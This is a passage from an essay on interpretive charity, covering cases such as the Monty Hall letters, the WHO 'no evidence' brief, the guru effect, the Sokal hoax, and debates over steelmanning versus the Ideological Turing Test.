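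In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is fair, because people in a field have an interest in claiming its questions for themselves. When Colin McGinn, whose objections to Davidson came up earlier, published a book on disgust, reviewers complained that he had ignored the scientific research on it. McGinn replied that his main question belonged to philosophy alone. A reader who doesn't know whether he was right can't use his standing as a philosopher to decide how much charity his claims deserve.

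Trespassing weakens the first premise but does not affect the second. Experts who discuss another field may use its words oddly, as laypeople do. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist, has called philosophy "useless", and Ballantyne suspects that Tyson has a poor idea of what philosophy is. Tyson is in much the same position as Burge's patient with arthritis. Tyson wants to talk about what philosophers do, so it is better to say that he is wrong about it than to make his remark true by supposing that he uses "philosophy" as a name for something that really is useless.

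### Meaning something sensible and being right

The argument for charity, where it works, shows that the expert did not mean something plainly false. Listeners often also conclude that what she meant is true, but that needs a separate argument.

Suppose an economist says on the radio that raising the minimum wage doesn't put people out of work. A listener objects that a minimum wage of a thousand pounds an hour would put nearly everyone out of work. The economist surely knows this, so she must have meant that rises of the size governments usually make put few people out of work. That is a sensible claim, but economists have argued over it for decades.

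The first premise is that experts are rarely wrong about *basic* matters. The claim about a thousand pounds an hour is basic, but the subtler claim that the listener substitutes for it is not, so the premise no longer supports the conclusion that the economist is right. By Fileva's test, the listener has an expert's opinion.

Even an expert who has done everything well can be wrong. Ballantyne's example is Isaac Newton, who was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken. A historian who reads Newton charitably will find out what he thought about space and time, but must consider separately whether he was right.

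### The Monty Hall letters

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, who wrote a column in the American magazine *Parade* and held a Guinness record for the highest IQ, answered a reader's puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, say No. 1. The host, who knows what is behind the doors, opens another, say No. 3, to reveal a goat, and offers to let her switch to No. 2. The reader asked whether she should switch.

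Vos Savant said the contestant should switch. The contestant's first choice has a one in three chance of being right. If the host always opens a door with a goat, he can do so whatever she chose, so she learns nothing new about her own door from seeing the goat. Her chance of winning is therefore still one in three if she stays, and two in three if she switches.

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991), in the *New York Times*, reported that Marilyn vos Savant estimated she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her answer. Close to 1,000 came from people who signed with a doctorate, many on the letterheads of mathematics and science departments. They generally held that the two remaining doors were equally likely to hide the car, so switching made no difference.

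Their answer is right if the host follows a different rule. We know from the puzzle what he did on one occasion, but not what he would have done if the contestant had picked another door. Williams (1991) works out four possible rules in *The Monty Hall Controversy*, a set of teaching notes. The table lists these and a fifth, in which the host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal a goat. The middle columns give the chance that a contestant will see a goat and be offered a switch, depending on what is behind the door she picked.

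| Host's rule | If she picked the car | If she picked a goat | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat and offers the switch | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always offers if she picked the car, half the time if not | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens one of the other doors at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers only if she picked the car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers only if she picked a goat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

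In the second and third rows, a contestant has a one in three chance of picking the car, and she then always gets the offer. She has a two in three chance of picking a goat, but she then gets the offer only half the time, so her chance of picking a goat and getting the offer is also one in three. So among contestants who get the offer, half have already picked the car.

Monty Hall, who had hosted the real show, noticed that the wording left open whether the host must always offer the switch, as did others, including the mathematics writer Martin Gardner and Persi Diaconis, a Harvard professor of probability. At his dining table, Hall first let Tierney play ten rounds without switching, in which Tierney won four cars, and then ten with switching, in which he won eight. Hall then reread the column, began offering the switch only when Tierney had picked the car, and won every round.

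A charitable reader might therefore suppose that the professors had in mind one of the rules that make the answer 1/2. The letters that vos Savant printed count against this. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, wrote that showing one door to be a loser raises the chance of each remaining door to 1/2, "neither of which has any reason to be more likely". He did not mention how the host decides what to do. His argument would be correct if the host had opened a door at random, but he made the mistake of arguing as if the host's method made no difference.

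Vos Savant's column also made it hard to read the puzzle as having a host who opens doors at random. Posner (1991), in *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy*, reprints her explanation, in which she asks the reader to imagine a million doors and a host who "will always avoid the one with the prize". In December she published a grid showing that a contestant who stays wins one game in three. Mathematicians kept telling her she was wrong, and in February she printed a letter from a Georgetown professor, E. Ray Bobo, who called her "utterly incorrect" and asked how many irate mathematicians it would take to change her mind.

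Sachs later wrote to vos Savant again to concede. He told Tierney that "after removing my foot from my mouth I'm now eating humble pie", and called the affair an intense professional embarrassment. Tversky and Kahneman's test also suggests that he had made a reasoning error, since someone who had only misread the puzzle would have protested that he knew the answer all along. Vos Savant said she would not have minded an objection about the host's rule, but that her critics "never got beyond their first mistaken impression".

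This evidence is incomplete because vos Savant chose which letters to print and shortened some of them, so a few of the thousand writers with doctorates may have seen the problem with the wording. Anyone who finds a reading on which 1/2 is correct must also show that the writers had it in mind. Cecil Adams, who wrote the newspaper column The Straight Dope, first attacked vos Savant's answer and only later worked out the rule in the table's second row. That rule makes the odds even, but it was not his original reason for saying they were, and he admitted that he had jumped to an unwarranted conclusion.

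The letters show where the first premise fails. The writers were mathematicians commenting on mathematics, and many were presumably good at it. But few had studied this puzzle, and they were reporting a first impression of a question that most people get wrong. Diaconis said that his first reaction to similar problems had been wrong time after time. Gardner and Diaconis, who saw the loophole, had both already published analyses of versions of the puzzle. Even Hall, who had run the game for decades, at first agreed with vos Savant's answer and saw the loophole only when he read her column carefully.

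Everett Harman wrote to vos Savant that it would be a very bad sign for the country if so many people with doctorates were mistaken. Agreement among experts is usually good evidence, but Fileva warns laypeople to consider how the experts came to agree. These experts agreed because they shared an intuition, so a thousand letters were little better evidence than one. Readers could also check the answer themselves with three playing cards. Vos Savant asked schools to play 200 games without switching and 200 with switching. If she was right, players should win about 67 games without switching and 133 with it, rather than the 100 of each that her critics' answer implied.

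### "No evidence"

In April 2020, some governments were considering "immunity passports", which would let people with antibodies to the new coronavirus travel or return to work. In a scientific brief of 24 April, *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020), the World Health Organization wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered and had antibodies "are protected from a second infection". The sentence was unclear, and many people drew a false conclusion from it.

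Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, set out two ways to read the WHO's statement that there was no evidence of immunity to the coronavirus. Scientists may have looked for immunity and failed to find it, in which case there is probably none. Or they may not have looked yet, in which case there might well be some. News editors tended towards the first reading. According to The Washington Times, Bloomberg's headline was "WHO Warns That You May Catch Coronavirus More Than Once".

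The rest of the brief supports the second reading. The WHO stated that as of 24 April "no study has evaluated" whether antibodies protect people from a later infection, and that most studies had found antibodies in people who had recovered. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to *guarantee* the accuracy of an immunity passport, which is a much higher standard than having some reason to expect protection.

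The WHO corrected the impression the next day. In a clarification quoted by UN News (2020), it said it expected most infected people to develop antibodies that "will provide some level of protection", but didn't yet know how much or for how long. It also deleted the original tweet, according to the magazine Reason. In May 2021 the WHO replaced the brief with another, *COVID-19 natural immunity* (2021). By then, four large studies from Britain, the United States and Denmark had estimated that infection gave 80–90% protection against reinfection for up to seven months, though only about 50% in people over 65.

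So a listener who doubted that the WHO meant to deny immunity was right. The sentence was within the organization's field, and its experts had considered the exact question. What they meant was true if "evidence" means a study that tested the matter directly, but false in the everyday sense of the word, because antibodies in recovered patients are some evidence of protection. The WHO's clarification mentioned no new study, so its expectation of protection must have rested on what it already knew the day before.

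The readers misunderstood, but the writers also deserve some blame. Like the companion who calls a ketch a yawl, the WHO knew its subject but chose words that would mislead many listeners. Brown and de Barra go further and argue that the ambiguity let the WHO suggest a gloomy view of immunity, and so of immunity passports, without committing itself to that view. The plain statement further down and the quick correction are evidence that the WHO did not intend to mislead, though people who had seen only the tweet did not have the plain statement.

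Other health experts use the phrase "no evidence" in both ways. Astral Codex Ten's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* contrasts early statements that there was no evidence of the coronavirus spreading between people with a later headline about "no evidence" that vaccines had killed 45,000 people. The early statements meant that nobody had yet shown such spread, which soon turned out to be real. The headline meant that the claim was false. A reader who takes both in the same sense will be wrong about one of them. According to Sotala (2013), *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence*, a scientist who tells a layperson that there is no scientific evidence for a new treatment tends to mean roughly that it might work, but that the successes he has heard of could be coincidence.

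Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, notes that arguments from such statements are warranted only under certain conditions. The most important is that somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found evidence if there were any. If a hundred large studies find no link between a vaccine and an illness, the link is probably absent or very small. If nobody has studied the question, the lack of studies is not evidence either way, and listeners have no reason to change their opinion.

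A post called *Heuristic* on a discussion forum suggests replacing "no evidence" with "no reason" and seeing whether the sentence still seems true. The WHO's sentence fails this test, because there was *some* reason to think that recovered patients had protection, as people do after many other infections. The sentence about vaccine deaths passes. The test relies on what the listener knows, so it works badly on subjects she knows nothing about.

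Experts can also mislead by sounding too uncertain. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to say that there was no link between vaccines and autism, but in 2025 it changed its information to emphasize that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of this information, and concludes that subtle changes of wording can significantly affect how people see vaccines and the authorities. Strictly speaking, hardly any harm can be ruled out completely, but a listener who assumes that the agency had a good reason to mention a possible link will take the new wording as a warning.

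### Telling a misunderstanding from a mistake

Asking the expert is the best way to find out which of the two has happened, as long as the question doesn't give away the answer. If the listener asks the geneticist, "Surely you don't mean that food makes no difference?", she will probably say no, whatever she had in mind. It is better to ask what would happen to people's heights in a famine. A good question for vos Savant's critics would have been whether their answer would change if the host always had to show a goat and offer the switch. Someone thinking of a different rule would have said yes, but Sachs, judging by his letter, would have said no.

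A listener who can't ask an expert what they meant can often read a more technical version of the claim. Experts leave qualifications out of interviews and headlines and put them in papers, as the WHO put its most useful sentence lower down in the brief. If the paper contains the missing qualification, the listener or a journalist has misunderstood. If it makes the same startling claim and argues for it, the expert probably means it, and the listener can examine the argument.

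She can also see whether the expert's colleagues object. Pauling's critics in medicine had run studies, and they objected to the claim itself, not to a journalist's version of it. Ballantyne reports that atheist philosophers of religion are among those who say Dawkins fails to engage with the real issues. They share his conclusion, so they can't be objecting only because they dislike it.

Silence from colleagues is weaker evidence, because they may not have noticed the remark or may not think it worth correcting. Their support can also mislead if they answer as quickly as the expert did. People who have worked on the question itself are a better guide. For the Monty Hall puzzle, Gardner's 1959 article on an earlier version would have been more useful than a thousand letters.

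## Reputation, obscurity and unequal charity

An expert's reputation gives listeners a reason to look for a sensible meaning in what she says. If they then count that meaning in her favour, her reputation grows, even though they may have supplied much of the meaning themselves. When listeners presume that a speaker is ignorant, they may settle for a foolish reading of what he says and treat it as proof that they were right about him.

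### The guru effect

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described how this happens to admired thinkers in *The Guru Effect* (2010). Obscurity is normally a fault, but readers of an intellectual guru, Sperber wrote, all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". The explanation relies on how people interpret speech in general. Sperber holds that a listener considers the meanings that come to mind most easily and stops at the first that tells her enough to repay the effort of working it out. The effect then builds up as follows:

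1. A speaker whom people respect says something obscure.
2. Listeners assume that it must be worth understanding, so they pass over trivial meanings that they would accept from anybody else.
3. The harder they have to work, the more they expect to find.
4. Some of them think of something interesting and credit the speaker with it. Others find nothing and conclude that the idea is beyond them.
5. Both groups now think more highly of the speaker, so they will try even harder with the next obscure remark.
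6. They tell other people, who take this admiration as further evidence that the speaker is profound.

Suppose a famous critic writes that "a novel is a wound that reads us." A student thinks about this for an evening and decides that a good novel makes readers notice their own griefs. The idea may be good, but it is largely the student's. If a schoolboy had written the critic's sentence in an essay, his teacher would probably have marked it as unclear.

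Obscurity should raise a reader's opinion of an author only if profound authors are more likely than muddled ones to be obscure. Suppose instead that a profound author writes an impenetrable page 10% of the time and a muddled one 40% of the time. A reader who was 90% sure that an author was profound should be only about 69% sure after reading such a page. In a technical subject, a layperson finds nearly every page impenetrable, whoever wrote it, so she can infer almost nothing about the author from the difficulty.

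### Nonsense from a scientist

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (2022), Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues tested how much a speaker's authority adds to the credibility of meaningless statements. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two short passages from a website that strings New Age buzzwords together into grammatical sentences. One passage appeared beside a photograph of a man in robes, introduced as a spiritual authority. The other appeared beside a photograph of a man in an old-fashioned suit in front of a chalkboard of equations, introduced as an authority on particle physics. The researchers varied which passage went with which man.

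On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on average, and the scientist's average was higher in all 24 countries. Seventy-six percent of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, and 55% rated the guru's that high. The gap was smaller among religious people but did not disappear. Hoogeveen and colleagues had originally predicted no overall difference between the two men.

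The typical rating was the midpoint, so many participants may only have meant that they couldn't tell. They also had nothing to gain by being accurate. Both passages were attributed to a speaker, so the experiment can't separate trust in the scientist from distrust of the guru. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention another study in which people found anonymous nonsense less profound than nonsense attributed to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama.

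These results support the second step of the guru effect better than the others. Participants spent longer on the scientist's passage, as expected if listeners work harder for a respected speaker, but only by about a second (a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0), and they remembered its words no better. The experiment included no plain statement for comparison, so it doesn't show that obscurity helps. Some earlier experiments suggest that it does, because people thought better of a claim when irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation was added to it, though only if they had little training in the subject. Hoogeveen and colleagues also did not ask whether participants thought more highly of the physicist afterwards, which is what would keep the process going.

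### The Sokal hoax

In the spring of 1996 the American cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, that presented physical reality as a social and linguistic construct. Sokal then announced in the magazine *Lingua Franca* that the article was a parody. He had wanted to find out whether the journal would publish something "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' opinions.

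In a letter published in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel picked out a passage in which Sokal wrote that liberal feminists are often content to be "pro-choice", just as liberal mathematicians are often content to add only the "axiom of choice" to their set theory. The axiom, which has nothing to do with abortion, says that for any collection of non-empty sets that share no members, there is a set containing exactly one member from each.

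Andrew Ross, one of the journal's editors, explained in a message to an email list in May 1996 why they had published Sokal's article. He wrote that they had thought it "a little hokey", and would have rejected it as outdated if a humanist or social scientist had sent it. Because it came from a physicist, they took it for an earnest, awkward attempt to find support in philosophy for developments in physics. They read it "more as an act of good faith" than as scholarship whose worth they had to judge. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. He refused, and they later put the article in a special issue on the quarrel between scientists and their critics. According to Discover's *I Refute It Thus*, they also argued that it was reasonable to assume an established physicist would have the physics right.

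The editors trusted Sokal's physics because he was an expert on it, and made allowances for his philosophy because it was outside his field. Both are common ways of being charitable, but a reader who uses them together will find no sentence in the article that counts against its author.

Some people still read the article charitably after Sokal confessed to the hoax. Ross reported that one editor suspected it had never been a parody and that Sokal had merely changed his mind. Steven Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, admitted in a letter to Lingua Franca that he had not spotted the hoax either. He had thought Sokal was overimpressed by cultural studies because physicists learn so little of their own history, and he added that Sokal's tone since the hoax suggested this might not be far off.

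The literary critic Stanley Fish defended the editors by arguing that research depends on trusting colleagues to be sincere. Boghossian and Nagel replied that a referee has to trust a scientist's report of an experiment because she can't repeat it, but that Sokal's article contained only arguments, which anyone could judge from the text without knowing whether he believed them.

The hoax is weak evidence about cultural studies as a whole, since Sokal sent one article to one journal that had no outside reviewers, and he called his own experiment uncontrolled. The editors' account is also open to doubt, because they gave it after the hoax had embarrassed them, when it was more comfortable to say they had indulged Sokal than that they had admired him. Sokal disputed parts of it in his reply. Ross later wrote that the editors had hesitated considerably before accepting the article, and had taken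 its author for a physicist with progressive politics who was serious about criticizing science. Thirty years after the hoax, Bruce Robbins, the other co-editor, recalled in *Belittled Magazine* that only four people at the journal had read the submission, all of them in favour. He called accepting it "a dumb mistake". If his memory is right, the editors liked the article more than their first account suggested, and flattery probably mattered as much as Sokal's standing as a physicist.

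### Great dead philosophers

Nobody can ask Kant what he meant, so his interpreters have to choose between readings, and many teachers advise them to choose charitably. According to Edward (2022), in *An alternative to charitable interpretation, with H.L.A. Hart*, this advice applies when two readings fit the text and its historical context equally well, and better than any other. The charitable interpreter then prefers the reading that contains less error, judged by her own beliefs.

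One argument for looking for the best available position is that the philosophers people still read are mostly those who thought well, so the better reading is more likely to be what they meant. Another is that a reader who wants help with a philosophical problem will learn more from a good argument than a bad one.

Stern, in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?*, argues that reading for meaning and reading for philosophy are different aims. The first is to find out what the author thought, good or bad, and the second is to find good ideas, even if the author didn't have them. Charity is popular because it seems to let an interpreter do both at once, but Stern suspects that charitable interpreters are often only reading for philosophy.

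Interpreters may disagree about which reading is more charitable. Suppose that in the seventeenth century it was rational to believe in witches, and that a woman of that time accused her neighbour of being one. If she meant it, she was rational but wrong, whereas if she didn't believe in witches, she was right about them but lying about her neighbour. Neither reading is plainly more charitable, and philosophers disagree about how much truth and rationality matter.

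The other difficulty is that even the best philosophers sometimes meant the less sensible of two possible claims, although Stern found interpreters who treat their author as infallible. Suppose a great philosopher leaves 20 passages ambiguous between a sound claim and a blunder, and meant the sound claim 80% of the time. An interpreter who always chooses the sound reading is more likely to be right than wrong about each passage. But she should expect to be wrong about four of them, and if the passages are independent, the chance that he made no blunders at all is about 1%. A book that presents him as never blundering is therefore almost certainly wrong about him, even though each choice in it was reasonable. A listener who resets her estimate of a speaker's competence after every odd remark makes the same mistake.

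A philosopher's reputation may also be partly due to earlier interpreters. If commentators have repaired his arguments for two hundred years, they deserve some of the admiration. An interpreter who then cites his greatness to justify another repair is treating the earlier repairs as evidence of his competence.

Edward's definition limits the damage, because it allows charity only to break a tie. But an interpreter who hopes to find a good argument can easily persuade herself that two readings fit the text equally well when one of them fits better. She can sometimes avoid the choice by making an objection that applies to both readings. Edward describes how the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart read John Rawls's principle of equal liberty first as covering all freedom from interference and then as covering only certain basic liberties. Hart objected to both versions that the law sometimes restricts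 liberty to prevent harms other than the loss of liberty, such as gross invasions of privacy by the press.

Stern does not object to improving a philosopher's ideas. He imagines a bookshop with two books on Mary Wollstonecraft, one that reports what she thought and one that adapts her ideas for present-day feminism. He would happily read both, but nobody wants the second presented as if it were the first.

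### Worse readings for people presumed ignorant

Andrew Peet (2017), in *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*, describes the opposite case, which he calls interpretive injustice, where a listener's prejudiced stereotype leads her to attribute to a speaker a message the speaker never intended. The philosopher Miranda Fricker had already described how prejudice makes listeners trust some people too little. Peet argues that prejudice can affect listeners earlier, when they decide what the person said.

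Peet imagines two equally good informants, Max and Sally. When a remark is ambiguous, the listener gives Max the more plausible reading and Sally the less plausible one. Sally's remarks therefore sound wrong more often, and sometimes the listener believes one and later finds out that it was false. The listener ends up with what look like good reasons to trust Sally less.

The invented figures from the quay show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a listener starts 98% sure that Max knows boats but, for no good reason, only 80% sure that Sally does, and each of them calls a ketch a yawl. The listener will decide that Max used the word oddly and that Sally misjudged the boat. If she treats both conclusions as certain, her confidence that Max knows boats stays at 98%, while her confidence that Sally does falls to 10%. From those starting points, the evidence supports 86% for Max and 33% for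 Sally.

Sally can regain the listener's trust if the listener hears her ordinary remarks as ordinary, since about five of them make up for one odd remark. But if prejudice makes one in five of her remarks sound false, that trust will fall on average, no matter how much she knows about boats.

For evidence, Peet cites a study in which investors preferred business pitches by men to identical pitches by women, and rated the men's as more logical and more factual. Peet infers that the investors took the same words to mean different things. For example, they might have heard "we aim to achieve" as close to a promise from a man and as a hope from a woman. But they may have understood both speakers in the same way and trusted the women less, which would be the injustice that Fricker described. Other experiments show more directly that listeners use stereotypes about a speaker to work out meaning,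 though not how often this makes their understanding worse. When someone with an upper-class accent mentioned having a large tattoo, listeners' brains responded much as they do to a word that makes no sense in its sentence.

Peet's most detailed example adapts the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is falsely accused of rape. In Peet's version, Robinson explains that he visited his accuser's home because she seemed vulnerable. He means that she needed help, but prejudiced listeners hear him admit to seeing her as an easy target. Asked to explain, he says that she seemed to need a man, meaning somebody to do the heavy work, and they hear something worse. If he tries again, they will think he is backtracking. Asking a speaker what he meant usually clears up a misunderstanding, but these listeners interpret his answers with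 the same prejudice.

Peet also thinks that unusually generous readings can be unfair to other people. Philosophers at prestigious universities may get more charitable readings than philosophers elsewhere, who then have to compete with improved versions of their rivals' arguments.

Dominik (2025) defines interpretive injustice more broadly, as interpreting a statement using the concepts of a social group other than the speaker's when the two groups' concepts differ in relevant ways. Members of dominant groups can suffer it too. On this definition, a listener with no prejudice against people from Salcombe might still wrong a Salcombe sailor by holding him to the usual definition of "yawl". That seems harsh on a listener who had no way of knowing the local usage.

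### Breaking both circles

If readers don't know who made a statement, they can't give the speaker credit or blame in advance. The editors of *Social Text* said they would have rejected Sokal's article if they had not known that a physicist wrote it. Investors who read pitches without names could not favour pitches by men.

But removing the name also removes useful evidence. A reader who doesn't know that a geneticist wrote "height is highly heritable" may miss the technical sense of the word, and a reader who doesn't know that a letter came from Salcombe will picture the wrong boat. Peet accepts that accurate judgements about a speaker help listeners understand.

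A listener could settle on a reading before learning who spoke. She writes down what the statement might mean, how well each meaning fits the words, and what would show each to be false. When she learns the speaker's name, she changes the reading only in light of facts that suggest how the speaker uses words, such as a home port or a profession. She considers the speaker's reputation afterwards, when she decides whether to believe the statement.

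This procedure has a drawback, because a speaker's knowledge of the subject is also evidence of what he meant. The drawback is worth accepting when the listener has reason to distrust her own opinion of the speaker, as she might with a celebrated thinker or with someone from a group she has heard mocked all her life. She can't count on noticing that her opinion is unreliable. *Implicit bias, epistemic injustice, and pragmatic stereotypes* (Björkholm 2025) argues that people can talk as if they accepted a stereotype that they sincerely reject.

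A simpler check for obscure writing is to have several readers independently write down what a passage says. Physicists' accounts of a difficult page of physics should largely agree, but readers' accounts of a passage from the New Age website will probably have little in common, which would show that the readers had supplied the meaning.

Fricker's remedy for prejudice is for listeners to notice when it may have lowered their trust in a speaker, and to raise that trust to compensate. Peet warns that this can backfire if the listener goes on misreading the speaker. Suppose Sally says something true, and the listener takes her to mean something false. A listener who now trusts Sally more will believe the falsehood, and still won't learn what Sally was trying to say.

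Peet therefore recommends that listeners who have reason to doubt their reading of a speaker look for more evidence of what the speaker meant. This takes effort, and people may start to avoid conversations that demand it, which would further disadvantage the speakers it was supposed to help. Peet would have listeners save the effort for cases where a misreading would do serious harm. A juror should make that effort over the word "vulnerable", for example.

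## Charity as a rule of argument

People who answer arguments have to decide whether the arguments are good, as well as what they mean, and critical thinking textbooks offer them a version of charity to help. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Scriven told students to make "the best, rather than the worst, possible interpretation" of whatever they were criticizing, and not to pounce on a slip of the tongue or an unimportant point that the author put badly. Scriven acknowledged that people often do mean things that are false.

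Scriven defended the rule partly on practical grounds. If a critic refutes a careless version of an argument, its author can reword it, and the critic has to start again. This reason doesn't apply when the author isn't quick enough to reword the argument. The two main defences of the rule appeal to fairness and to truth.

Stevens developed the fairness defence of charity in a 2021 paper. Two people arguing in good faith each try to give reasons and to weigh the other's. Someone who wants her own reasons heard but makes no effort to find the other person's is free-riding. Stevens considers this disrespectful and harmful, because people's well-being depends partly on being able to take part in such exchanges. The duty to be charitable isn't absolute, and the effort it demands varies with the kind of conversation.

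In the early 1980s, Jonathan Adler defended charity as a way to find the truth. He argued that a critic who wants to know whether a line of reasoning works should state it as strongly as she can, because that tests it more severely. If the strongest version fails, the reasoning itself is probably at fault, whereas a clumsy version may fail because of its wording and lead her to throw away a good idea.

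Critics can disagree about which version of an argument is strongest. Lewiński imagines someone saying, "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring." Adler's test calls for the bolder claim that all mathematicians are boring. A reader who wants the premise to be easy to defend would choose "some mathematicians are boring", which is surely true but gives the speaker hardly any reason to turn down this particular mathematician.

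Fairness to the arguer can also be unfair to other people. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Trudy Govier (1987) discusses a newspaper column by William Gold about the boycott of the 1984 Olympics. Gold wrote that the nuclear weapons then in place "will not disappear". He may have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would last for the foreseeable future. The textbook rule favours the modest claim, which is much easier to believe. But Gold had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some of them might accept the modest claim and come away believing the bold one. Govier thinks a critic with an audience of her own ought to point out the ambiguity.

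### Improving an argument and reporting it

Govier also objects to Adler's defence. A critic who improves an argument's premises learns whether the conclusion follows from the improved premises, which may not be the ones the arguer gave. A critic who cares only whether the conclusion is true can collect the best reasons on each side without interpreting the arguer.

Someone who steelmans an argument accepts this risk, because she sets out to answer a stronger version than the one she heard, which the speaker may never have thought of. Replacing his argument may also remove the evidence of what he understood, including any mistake he made. Stevens adds that the speaker then loses the chance to learn from criticism of what he actually said.

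A dispute on an internet forum shows how this happens. It concerned two results that people often mention together:

- The VNM theorem, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some measure of utility.
- Dutch book arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, hold that people's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because beliefs that break them go with bets that look fair one by one but together guarantee a loss.

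Suppose someone is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. He should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets together cost him £1.20 and will pay him £1 whether or not it rains.

One participant in the dispute doubted that Dutch book arguments apply to people who can ignore a bet, and asked for real examples. Another defended the arguments by pointing to an earlier remark that one can treat ignoring an offer as a choice and derive the VNM theorem as usual. The critic objected that the VNM theorem was a separate matter. The defender apologized for the imprecise language and asked the critic to "just be charitable" and read "VNM" as "Dutch book".

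Correcting the name helps the discussion. The defender's reply now answers the objection, because someone who treats refusing a bet as a kind of bet can't avoid betting by ignoring the bet. The defender also said that a person who crosses the street is betting on not being run over. The critic could now dispute that claim, and would gain nothing by continuing to attack the wrong name.

But the error is still evidence of how well the defender knew the subject. The defender had earlier written that the "whole point of VNM" was to show that people need utility functions if they want to avoid a Dutch book. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Some people make a separate argument that they should, because those who violate certain axioms can lose money for nothing. The defender had apparently confused the theorem with a reason for accepting its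 axioms, which is a bigger mistake than writing the wrong name. Still, the defender used the term "Dutch book theorems" correctly elsewhere in the same comment, so the confusion was partial. The critic later complained that such charity replaces a coherent but wrong statement with a different one that is right.

### The dispute over steelmanning

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people should stop treating charity as a virtue in argument, mainly because the word blurs two aims, being friendly to people and having accurate beliefs about them. What someone believes is a question of fact, but he thinks charitable readers answer it as if they were sharing out points fairly among the players in a game.

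Bensinger would have people try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test instead. The economist Bryan Caplan named it after Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. To pass Caplan's version, a person must state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its holders do. Bensinger asks people to match only the substance of the view, not the way its holders talk.

A person who takes this test has to reproduce the mistakes in the view she is presenting. To pass as the defender of Dutch book arguments, she would have to argue that avoiding a Dutch book is the whole point of the VNM theorem, which a steelman would leave out. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who writes that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

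Zack Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to learn about the world, not about other people's opinions of it. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to fix it and see whether it then exposes a real weakness. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. He doesn't want critics to master his views before they speak, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. He admits that he couldn't pass the Ideological Turing Test for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning to pass it is worth his time.

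The comparison with programming works well because programmers can test the improved code without knowing what their colleague had in mind. But if they are deciding whether to let him change the payroll system unsupervised, they should look at his original code.

Abram Demski, who also replied to Bensinger, gives an example in which an improved version of an argument would have saved time. Demski argued with a religious person about free will for over an hour, defending the view that it is compatible with determinism. At the end, the other person said Demski had to be right in some sense, because people have free will even though God has perfect knowledge of the future. They had been objecting to wording they found misleading. Demski thinks they could have had a better argument if this version had come up sooner.

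It would have helped because Demski was there and could say whether it captured his point. Demski says that a listener should keep track of where her translation of the other person's view fits worst. Bensinger answers that people seldom distinguish clearly between an argument and its conclusion, so a listener who starts by improving the argument can easily end up discussing a different claim.

Trying to pass the test also takes time and can fail. On the same forum, one participant spent hours reading another's comments and writing a summary of his views. The second participant later called the summary part passable paraphrase and part caricature, and doubted that such efforts were worthwhile. Others answered that the misunderstanding would have existed without the summary, and that only putting it in writing gave him the chance to correct it. He had not corrected it when the summary was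 posted.

Davis and Bensinger agree on more than their titles suggest. Davis accepts that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and that the right remedy is then to ask them to restate the original. Bensinger calls steelmanning useful for thinking of new ideas. They disagree mostly about whether people in an ordinary argument are trying to learn about the subject or about each other.

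The blogger Scott Alexander made "charity over absurdity" the motto of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He advises readers who can't see how anyone could believe something so stupid to suspect first "a failure of understanding on your part". He illustrates this with an example from G.K. Chesterton, in which a traveller finds a fence, sees no reason for it and takes it down. In Alexander's telling, the traveller is then gored by a bull that the fence had kept in.

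Alexander's advice is close to Quine's maxim about silliness and bad translation, but it concerns why people believe things more than what their words mean. A reader who follows it doesn't have to replace the belief with a better one, and she can still firmly reject the original once she understands why people find it attractive. The advice is most useful to someone who knows little about the subject or the people. The critic in the VNM dispute could state the theorem and identify the defender's mistake, so he had little reason to doubt his own understanding.

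### Charity to one side

When two people disagree about what a sentence meant, an onlooker may be unable to be charitable to both. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity. In his example, graduate students meet on a Monday after a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us managed to get a ticket". Another, who had heard that it was a disaster, demands to know how many.

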